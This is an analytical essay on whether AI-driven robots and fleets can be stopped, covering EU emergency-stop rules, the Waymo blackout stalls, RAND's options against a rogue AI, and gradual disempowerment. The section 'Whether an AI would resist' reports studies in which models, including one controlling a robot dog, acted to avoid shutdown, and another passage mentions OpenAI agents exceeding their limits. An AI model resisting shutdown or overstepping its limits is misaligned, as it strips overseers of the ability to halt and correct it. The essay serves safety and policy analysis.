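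The rules for machines driven by remote control are even closer to a fail-closed system. These machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if they receive no confirming signal within a set time.

These rules work well for one machine but not for a fleet. Supervisors can give orders only while they can see the robot's movements and surroundings, directly or through cameras. Read literally, this would prevent a maker from using the supervisory function to halt 100,000 robots at once, because nobody can watch 100,000 workplaces. The maker could build a separate system to stop the whole fleet, but the rules on stopping don't require one. When machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. That would cover a production line but probably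 not similar robots in different cities.

### Software that changes its own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and area of movement. The control systems must also record data about safety decisions made by software, and this data must be kept for a year. It must be possible at all times to correct the machines to keep them safe.

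The last requirement makes correction a legal duty, whereas China's AI Plus programme calls for "controllable" AI without defining the word. But the EU duty concerns the machine's physical safety rather than its goals more generally. It also doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction, so a robot might comply even if only its maker could change the software. The limit on tasks will be hard to apply to humanoids, because makers want to sell them as able to do almost anything.

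The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning from its work in a warehouse, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the maker trained in advance and that stays the same between updates. In either case, neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings in a way that could cause a hazard, and the maker must protect the control system against foreseeable attacks.

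According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess machine-learning components that ensure safety functions if their behaviour is self-evolving. When a safety system is built into a machine, this requirement covers only that system, not the rest of the machine. A vision system that stops a robot when a child walks in front of it might need outside approval, while the model that decides which shelf to tidy might not. If the second model made a plan that was harmful in a way the vision system couldn't recognise, the outside assessor might never have examined the model at fault.

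The EU has amended the Machinery Regulation twice. The first amendment, in 2024, dealt with goods needed in a crisis and did not change the rules on stopping. The second, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Machines will no longer have to meet the technical requirements for high-risk systems directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

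One of the AI Act requirements that the Commission has to carry over is human oversight, which includes a way for a person to interrupt the AI system and bring it to a safe halt. This could extend the law from stopping a robot's body to stopping the AI that controls it, at least where the AI counts as high-risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French workplace safety organisation, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The general safety requirements still apply from January 2027, but robots may be on sale for more than 18 months without the new AI requirements. If Tesla and the Chinese makers meet even part of their production targets, they could build hundreds of thousands of robots in that time.

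### Why robots may be easier to stop than software

Mass production makes it easier to give every robot a reliable emergency stop. An engineer can test one circuit design thoroughly, and the factory can then put it in every robot. A safety inspector can press the stop button on a few robots and see whether they stop. EU law requires mobile machines to have an easily accessible way to disconnect the battery, so people nearby can cut the power if the button fails.

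Stopping AI in a data centre is harder to test than stopping a robot, and depends more on the company running the AI. For example, outsiders have little evidence that OpenAI's Control Room works as promised. A person who sees a robot crushing someone's hand can press its emergency stop button immediately, without the maker's permission. A robot's body also can't copy itself, as software can.

This argument is convincing for a single robot that is malfunctioning in front of someone. It also counts against the idea that robots would automatically make AI harder to control, since a company that replaced a software agent with a robot would add a stop that anyone nearby could use. However, if a mass-produced robot's emergency stop has a design fault that testing missed, every robot of that model will have it.

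### What the button can't do

An emergency stop button works only if someone can reach it. If it is on a humanoid's back, a person must come within arm's length of a machine that is already behaving dangerously, much closer than the three metres that Rodney Brooks advises keeping. A wireless stop would solve this if the robot also halted when it lost the signal. Reaching every robot is also a problem in a large fleet. If a worker needed 30 seconds to get to each robot, stopping 10,000 robots would take one person 83 hours and 100 people 50 minutes. That is too slow if the robots are all acting on the same bad instruction. Halting them together would be quicker, but it could cause other harm if people depended on them.

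Most emergency stops are also designed on the assumption that only a person will release the button. A humanoid robot can use equipment made for people, so it could release another robot's button and then press start. The regulation requires machines to have isolators, which are switches that disconnect the energy supply, and some of these must be lockable. A worker who locked the isolator and kept the key would make a restart much harder.

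Pressing a robot's emergency stop button halts its body but not necessarily the AI model controlling it. A model running in a data centre can continue to control other robots and may not detect that one has stopped. If the model runs on board, cutting power to the motors may leave the robot's computer on. This is often useful, because investigators may need its records, but the computer could still send messages. To stop the model, the operator would have to shut it down separately and check whether copies were running elsewhere.

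An emergency stop doesn't correct the underlying fault. A robot that grips people too tightly will do so again after a restart unless someone changes its software or hardware. EU authorities can order the maker to fix a dangerous product, and can have it withdrawn or recalled if the maker doesn't. These measures could eventually correct a whole fleet, but an investigation and a recall take much longer than an emergency stop.

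A company could also change a robot's behaviour by installing another AI model. If the robot's maker had not planned for this, and the new model created a hazard that required extra protective measures, the change could count as a "substantial modification". The company would then take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This gives companies a reason to be careful but doesn't physically prevent anyone from loading an unsafe model.

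### Whether an AI would resist

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a technical report from early 2026, found that an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that evidence of this kind does not show that AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

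Thorstad examines a software study and does not discuss the robot dog. In the study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that future models probably will too unless developers intervene. But nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on with their maths, and he warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task.

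He also thinks that unclear instructions explain much of the result. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why they were being shut down.

An urgent request to stop can also be evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad argues that such a request should make an AI that cares about people more willing to shut down. People who expect the AI to resist anyway have to argue that it would badly misunderstand what people want or largely not care about it. Agent-4, an AI in the AI 2027 scenario, has goals its makers did not intend, but a scenario can't show how likely such an AI is.

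Thorstad's criticism also applies to the robot-dog test, which doesn't show what an AI would do if lives depended on its stopping. Researchers can't safely run a test with a real catastrophe at stake, so direct evidence may never be available. The test's ten physical trials are also too few to give a reliable rate. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat these tests as proof that AI threatens human survival, but it doesn't justify leaving out an emergency stop, because engineers also fit them to guard against ordinary faults.

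Thorstad's main practical concern is that some ways of preventing AI from resisting shutdown make it less useful. One method trains a model to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, so it may give up large benefits that take longer to achieve. A separate stop circuit avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. Robot makers can therefore include one without first determining whether an AI would resist shutdown.

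## What it costs to stop machines that people depend on

A separate stop circuit can halt a robot whatever its AI does, but someone still has to decide that halting it is worth the disruption. The English writer Samuel Butler described an extreme form of this problem in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He wrote that machines were a new form of life that people were breeding and that would eventually rule them, and he proposed destroying every machine immediately. If people replied that this was impossible, he argued, this would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

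Butler's letter is partly a joke, and its conclusion is too strong. A city couldn't destroy its water pipes either, but its residents don't serve the pipes. Dependence on a machine becomes a loss of control only when people want to stop or change it but put up with it because they can't do without it. He was also asking about every machine at once, whereas a government worried about one faulty AI model could keep its tractors and trains.

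Butler recognised that machines also depended on people to build, fuel and repair them, and he expected machines to treat people kindly for that reason, much as people look after their horses. But he also pointed out that machines were already helping to make other machines and might one day reproduce by themselves. Robots that could run the whole AI production stack would bring that about.

### How a power cut stalled Waymo's cars

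Stopping a fleet can cause disruption even when nobody has lost control of it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, then began to stall in the streets.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which they can usually handle alone. A car that is unsure asks Waymo's remote staff, who advise the cars but don't drive them, to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This is a sensible precaution when one light fails, because someone usually answers promptly. That evening, hundreds of cars were driving among dark lights at once. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's transport regulator that requests began to far exceed normal volume at about 5 p.m., and that some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. It suspended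 the taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). According to the filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If all 70 operators had been on duty and each had needed 30 seconds per request, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, the last would have waited about six minutes. The same staff would have been more than adequate if the requests had arrived one at a time.

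Those 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. KQED and SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, evidently mistaking stops for cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that people had to retrieve 62 vehicles. It also cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day.

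Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo was treating the number of stops as confidential. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still lacked details of where the cars had stopped and for how long.

### What the stalled cars blocked

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the first crew had already arrived. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews through. In seven of the incidents, cars blocked the city's public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by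 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor himself texted Waymo the locations of stranded cars five times in three hours.

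SFMTA admits it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. It also thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

Stalled cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended passenger service. Reports of them peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, though some may have been about cars that had stalled earlier. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power.

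Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed Waymo's management of its operations rather than the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). This seems right, since each car did what Waymo had designed it to do. The cars failed closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does when its permission service goes down. A car that fails closed in a junction blocks traffic, whereas an AI model in a data centre only stops producing output. Robots that had to renew their permission every few minutes could block corridors and doorways throughout a city if they failed closed. They would need instructions to move out of the way before stopping, and enough on-board intelligence to do so.

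Stopping a fleet causes immediate disruption, and the work the machines would have done is lost. When Waymo's service stopped in San Francisco, the harm came mostly from the disruption. Going without Waymo was a minor inconvenience for most people, and one passenger got out and walked the last couple of blocks home, according to Transport Topics (2025). If the robots were doing essential work, losing that work could be much more harmful, and the harm would grow with every day they stood idle.

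Waymo's cars stopped during the power cut because they were waiting for a person's permission, and firefighters could move them by hand, so the incident provides no evidence about AI that resists shutdown. But even though the cars did not resist and the company wanted them off the roads, the stoppage delayed an ambulance and kept tow trucks busy. Resistance would add to that disruption.

### What Waymo changed

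Waymo now gets an alert when requests from its cars about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. It can also tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power. At a city hearing on 2 March, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars will then not "even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

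This should prevent the same jam from happening again, but only by taking people out of the decision. That is probably a good trade for traffic lights, because the cars handled most of them well on their own. The broader pattern is more worrying. Human approval causes the longest delays when every machine needs it at once, which tends to happen in an emergency, and the easiest way to end the delays is to stop requiring approval. A company with 100,000 humanoids would face the same pressure, even for decisions that people ought to check.

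Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency. It would not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, or promise to connect its software to the city's notices telling vehicles to avoid an area. A state law gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A faster hotline would help in such a case, but the crew would still have to wait for someone to move the car.

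### Stopping an AI everywhere at once

Stopping an AI that had spread around the world could cause far more harm than a traffic jam. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, considers an extreme case in which such an AI threatens humanity and can keep going without human maintainers. It examines three options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

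| Option | What it is meant to do | Harm to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage electronics and power grids with an electromagnetic pulse | Loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings and surge protection could shield much of the equipment |
| Shutting down the internet | Keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies | Disruption to finance, industry and public safety | The internet has no single off switch, and a capable AI might find other routes |
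| Specialised AI tools | Use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or find and delete it | The tools might themselves get out of control | The idea is still speculative |

The first option could easily make things worse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer also warns that an AI with shielded robots might survive the pulse and keep working, while people would have crippled their own power and communications, which they needed to fight it. Mass robot production would make this more likely, because the AI might then repair the power grid before people could.

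Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread globally. Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably achieve too little. Above all, they should prevent the situation from arising.

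His study is preliminary and doesn't show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would do much less damage and would probably be more useful in most incidents. The study is better evidence about when to act. When OpenAI halted its agents in July 2026, the harm was delayed research. If the same agents had been running on computers all over the world, stopping them all might have required measures as harmful as those in the table. A government therefore has a strong reason to act while one company can still stop the agents.

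Other work at RAND also favours preparing early. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response, and they wanted resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan already in place. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends preparing quick, flexible containment measures. Such plans may still fail. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

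### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how dependence on machines weakens control. Suppose an official shuts a system down whenever the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of stopping:

probability × loss > cost of stopping

If the disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm and stopping the system would cause 1, the official should act once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.1%. If society comes to rely on the system and stopping it would cause 50 units of harm, that threshold rises to 5%. A warning of a 2% chance of disaster would then justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, even though the switch would work equally well in both.

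An official would find this rule hard to follow even at 5%. At that probability, 19 out of 20 shutdowns would prove unnecessary. The public would see the empty shelves and cancelled operations but not the disaster that might have happened, so most officials would probably wait until they were much surer than the rule requires.

The rule also assumes that the shutdown works. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, the official would need a 10% probability of disaster, instead of 5%, to justify it. The options in Vermeer's study would cost a great deal and might not work.

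Whoever decides whether to stop the robots may count only part of the loss from a disaster. If stopping its robots would cost a company 50 units, and it would bear only 100 of the 1,000 units lost in a disaster, the company would benefit from stopping only if the probability of disaster were above 50%. A government would also hesitate to stop its country's machines if a rival country kept its own running and took away customers.

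In these terms, Butler's servitude begins when stopping the machines would do more harm than the disaster itself. The disaster would then have to be more than 100% likely to justify a shutdown, so no evidence could justify one. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a shutdown that does 50 is far below that point, but it is already harmful enough to make people ignore warnings they would once have acted on.

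One objection is that the loss in this example is far too small. If the disaster were human extinction, a loss of a million units might be more appropriate, and stopping the machines at a cost of 50 would then be justified at a probability of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. Officials who acted on every one-in-20,000 chance might be stopping the machines constantly, and people would soon take away their power to do so.

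The rule omits the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting can be wise if the danger develops slowly, as a fault in a robot's joints might, but it would be a serious mistake with an AI that was copying itself to new computers every hour.

### Making it cheaper to stop

Governments and companies can make a shutdown easier to order by preparing in ways that reduce its cost. In the example above, cutting the cost from 50 to 10 would lower the probability of disaster needed to justify a shutdown from 5% to 1%. Suppose officials received a warning of a 3% chance of disaster. Without the preparations, they would carry on and accept an expected loss of 30 units. If they had prepared, they would stop at a cost of 10, saving 20 units. Preparations that cost 1 unit a year would therefore pay for themselves if such a warning came at least once every 20 years.

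Manual fallback means keeping the equipment and skills to do the work without the AI. It worked in San Francisco, though slowly. A Waymo has a steering wheel, so once the company releases control, a firefighter can get in and drive it away. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, although Waymo knows of only two. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, so they couldn't move it this way. People need practice to take over more complicated work. Suppose a warehouse practiced by running without its robots one day in 20, and its human workers managed half the robots' output. It would lose 2.5% of its total output and would have to pay those workers or borrow them from elsewhere.

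A staged shutdown stops machines in groups, starting with those that people can most easily do without. A hospital might stop its cleaning robots first and its medicine deliveries last. Waymo's return of its cars in waves is the closest real example, but it began when the streets were already jammed, so it is weak evidence of how well a planned version would work. Staging also leaves some machines running longer, which is acceptable for an occasional fault but would be dangerous if someone had hijacked the fleet or if the AI would use the delay to resist.

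Keeping spare operators is expensive because most of them are idle most of the time. To handle 829 simultaneous requests within 30 seconds, when each takes 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed 829 operators on duty, or one per car, which would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi. A company could share staff among many cities, as Waymo does, because power cuts rarely hit all of them on the same day, but a bad software update could affect every city at once.

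Governments could also limit how much work machines take over. A driver for Uber and Lyft suggested to Axios that California should cap self-driving cars at 5% of ride-hailing vehicles. He wanted to protect drivers' jobs, but a cap would also keep human drivers available if the driverless cars had to stop. However, Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if the true reduction is smaller, a city that kept people driving purely as a reserve might have more crashes and injuries every year.

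Buying from several suppliers limits how much a customer loses when one fleet stops. Transport Topics reported that Elon Musk posted during the power cut that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected. This is better evidence for keeping human drivers as a backup than for using several suppliers, because Tesla's service in San Francisco still had a person in the driver's seat. Using several suppliers also does little against a problem that affects everyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the regional railway and the city's public transport also had to cut services. Customers who use several suppliers give up bulk discounts and have to maintain different kinds of machines, and they gain little protection if all the machines run the same AI model.

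We don't yet have evidence of how well these measures would work for humanoids, because hardly anyone depends on humanoids yet. For the same reason, now is a good time to introduce the measures, since an employer that has only just bought robots still has staff who know the work. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, which challenges the view that such precautions only slow a country down.

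Companies have little reason to pay for these measures, because most of the benefit goes to other people. SFMTA has therefore asked California to require driverless-car companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city, including on the road if the city asks. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address.

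## The gradual disempowerment argument

A government that hesitates to stop its robots because of the cost can still change its mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes how people could lose even that option without any AI rebelling. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that people lose influence over all three as AI removes that need. The paper is mainly about intellectual work and barely discusses robots. But software alone would leave farm work, policing and soldiering to people, who can strike or refuse orders, and robots could replace them too.

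This failure differs from that of OpenAI's agents, which went beyond their limits in July 2026. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly what its operators told it to, according to Wilbin's summary of an August 2025 interview. Someone could still switch each system off, but most people would have no say in who that was or what they decided.

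### The economy

People influence an economy by working and by spending. A company that needs bus drivers has to offer pay and conditions that drivers will accept, and their wages give other companies a reason to supply the food and housing the drivers want. Kulveit and colleagues class consumer choice, like voting, as an explicit means of control. They use the term "implicit alignment" for the less visible way the economy's need for workers leads companies to serve people's interests, without anyone having designed it to do so.

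If AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, the first companies to use it can cut their prices. Their competitors then have to follow or lose customers, even if their managers would rather keep their staff. As wages fall, households buy less, and companies earn more by selling to investors, governments and one another. A bus factory might switch to making cooling equipment for data centres without anyone deciding that people should have fewer buses. Managers may also leave investment decisions to AI, because a board that meets once a month would miss the best deals.

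*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) contains a simple formal model of this decline. It defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting what AI labour earns:

human economic power = human wages ÷ (human wages + AI earnings)

The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows. Suppose people earn 100 units, each new batch of AI labour halves that amount, and each batch earns 25 units. After three batches, people earn 12.5 units and AI earns 75, so people's share has fallen from 100% to 14%. The assumption about wages produces most of this fall, so the model illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. The model also leaves out who owns the AI. If the workers owned it, they would receive the other 86% too.

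### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law. These people can refuse, so rulers have to keep them reasonably content. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little revenue by letting its schools decay.

Changes to lawmaking might be harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Ministers would still sign the documents, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can persist after effective influence has disappeared. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. The comparison is imperfect because English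 kings lost much of their power openly, through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

### Why the economy and the state might not correct each other

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that AI reduces the need for people in the economy, the state and culture all at once. He accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states, but argues that relying on one system to rescue the others puts more strain on it. For example, a government could respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit calls this kind of answer a shell game because it moves the problem from one system to another.

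A state income would make people dependent on the same government they might need to oppose. The government would depend on AI companies for its revenue, so it would hesitate to restrict them, especially if they could move abroad. People without wages would also find it hard to put economic pressure on the state, because they couldn't threaten a strike and would have little money to organise a boycott. AI might also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape people's views of what is wrong.

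The same connections can protect people if they act early. Voters who still have wages can pay for campaigns and newspapers, and a government that still needs their taxes has reason to listen to them. So it matters a great deal whether laws on AI income pass before or after wages collapse.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their revenue from oil instead of from their citizens' work. *Position* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". The paper proposes taxing the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that AI models process.

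This does not describe Oman well, where child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had a similar resource income of just over $8,000 a year per person, but its rate fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

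A government whose revenue doesn't depend on citizens' work won't necessarily neglect them, because elections and fear of an uprising can each prevent neglect. Robots could remove the fear of an uprising, and perhaps also a losing government's reasons for accepting an election result.

### What robots change

If AI replaced office workers first, manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while, because other work would still depend on people to load ships and repair power lines. They might gain less in jobs that are easy to learn, because former office workers would compete for them. Robots could then end this advantage. For example, dockers couldn't close a port by striking if robots drove the lorries, loaded the ships and repaired the cranes.

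Replacing police and soldiers with robots would matter even more, because people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could suppress uprisings with a police force and army of completely loyal robots and drones. As with Musk's influence over Optimus, the danger would be that the robots were too obedient to one person. A cyberattack could also give the attacker control of the whole army instead of just disabling it.

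UBTech's border project is already a step towards using robots for police work, although that is far from using them to put down a revolt. The EU's emergency-stop rules won't cover robots designed for police or armies.

Robots could also restrain a ruler. Human soldiers have often fired on crowds, but a legislature could require police robots to refuse unlawful orders, record every command and halt if a court withdrew its permission. The legislature would have to impose these limits before the government had enough robots to ignore the court. Independent inspectors would also need to check that no software update had removed them.

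### A government that no longer needs its citizens

The government of a hypothetical democracy raises 100 billion a year: 80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending, 12 billion from company taxes and 8 billion from other sources. (Company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.) If half the workforce went on strike for a month, the government would lose about 3.3 billion in wage and spending taxes alone. To clear a large protest from the capital, it would need 20,000 police and soldiers to obey.

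Over the next 15 years, AI and robots take over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 80 billion | 10 billion |
| Taxes on companies, mostly for AI and robots | 12 billion | 82 billion |
| Taxes from people lost in the month-long strike | 3.3 billion | 0.4 billion |
| People who must obey to clear the protest | 20,000 | 200 |

Nobody has broken the law. Companies chose the cheaper workers, the tax office collected from whoever had the money, and the police bought robots because they were short of recruits. Then the government narrowly loses an election and claims the count was fraudulent. In the past, it would have had to leave office, because too many officials and police would have stopped obeying it. Now it needs only 200 robot operators, and it picked them for their loyalty. A court orders it to hand over power, but has no one to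 enforce the order.

The government in this example would need a new tax to collect revenue from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the United Kingdom, finds that a tax on robots misses the most durable profits, which go to the owners of the AI as licence fees. Ordinary corporation tax misses them too, because the companies that pay the fees can deduct them. The study therefore favours a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the profits as they leave the country. Without such a tax, the government could lose its old tax base and be too poor to support its citizens. The tax could let it support them, but it would no longer need their work.

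A legislature could reduce this danger by paying the levy into a fund that citizens own directly. It could also let either a court or an opposition party halt the police robots but require both to approve a restart, as Tesla could with Optimus. The country would still need some human police in case the court or the party halted the robots during a riot.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

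Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, criticises the argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that the AI would still have human owners, who would receive the income and could ask AI to invest it. If AI systems earned their own wages, a government could take more than half in tax and give it to people.

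Davidson thinks the more likely result is that a few people end up with most of the power. He doubts that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control, since only dozens of them would need to coordinate to keep it. If AI reliably does what people want, he guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

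Davidson's distinction matters for controllability because a small ruling group could still shut down a dangerous AI. That would be little comfort to everyone else, because in the example above, other citizens can no longer remove from power the few people who keep full control of the robots.

Ownership also gives less security than wages. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live on dividends depend entirely on the state to protect their property. Davidson suggests that the government could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would spread ownership widely, but a later government with loyal robots could confiscate the investments.

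Owners might also give up some control voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes human-owned companies run by AI agents. It says the owners of a successful company might pay its AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. The paper addresses the worry that such companies would speed up disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

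People will probably keep their votes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots become legal persons and outnumber human voters, but a legislature could prevent this by denying robots the vote. Making a government accept an election result would be harder if it no longer needed the cooperation of the people who voted against it.

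### Whether obedient AI would help people coordinate

Truthful AI could tell people they were losing influence and help them agree on a response. Davidson thinks this would make coordination fairly easy. Leaders of rival countries deal with one another repeatedly, so each can reward cooperation and punish cheating. He also expects people to have time to correct a gradual problem, because they will understand it better once it begins.

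*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a less optimistic view of armed forces, warning that human control may decline so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. An army that bought robots gradually might never debate whether it still needed soldiers who could refuse orders.

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. Two countries might want a deal but be unable to check each other's AI, because neither will let the other's system inspect its training data and code. He found this scenario more convincing than he expected, but still less worrying than AI that seeks power or people who use AI to seize it.

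Obedience by itself doesn't favour the public. An AI that follows its user's wishes would help a union organise a strike and help the employer replace the strikers. The side with more computing power and robots would probably gain more from the AI's help.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe developments that reinforce one another but leave out those that would slow them down, such as strikes and revolts. People who thought AI was taking their jobs would organise, even if the real cause was something else. His examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. The European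 Union's labour protections, for instance, might soften the shock.

Jedlička is right that people would not remain passive. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers against them. Robots would have made it easier for the government to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. Resistance would also divide people, because those whose jobs depended on AI would have a reason to defend it.

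The 2023 strike by American screenwriters is a more encouraging case. The writers won a contract that limits the use of AI, and they did so while studios still needed them. This supports both Jedlička's claim that workers can redirect a technology and Kulveit's claim that workers' power comes from being needed.

### Whether demand for human work would last

Some demand for human work would probably survive even if robots could do everything. Many parents would want a human teacher, and many patients would want a human nurse. These jobs could provide incomes only if someone paid for them. Parents without wages could not pay a teacher, and a government that gained nothing from educated workers might choose not to. A teachers' strike would also put little pressure on a government that could do without schools.

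People would have more power in jobs that robots could not do and the economy still needed. If Timothy Lee is right that robots will leave people the last few per cent of the work in many physical jobs, the workers who do it could keep considerable bargaining power for decades.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet documented a country in which AI removed the state's need for its people and the people then lost control of the state. The evidence on manual work comes mainly from ordinary industrial robots. A study of 13 Western European countries, cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to these robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. This suggests that displaced workers respond politically, as Jedlička expects. It doesn't show that robots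 caused their votes, or that these votes gave them more influence over automation.

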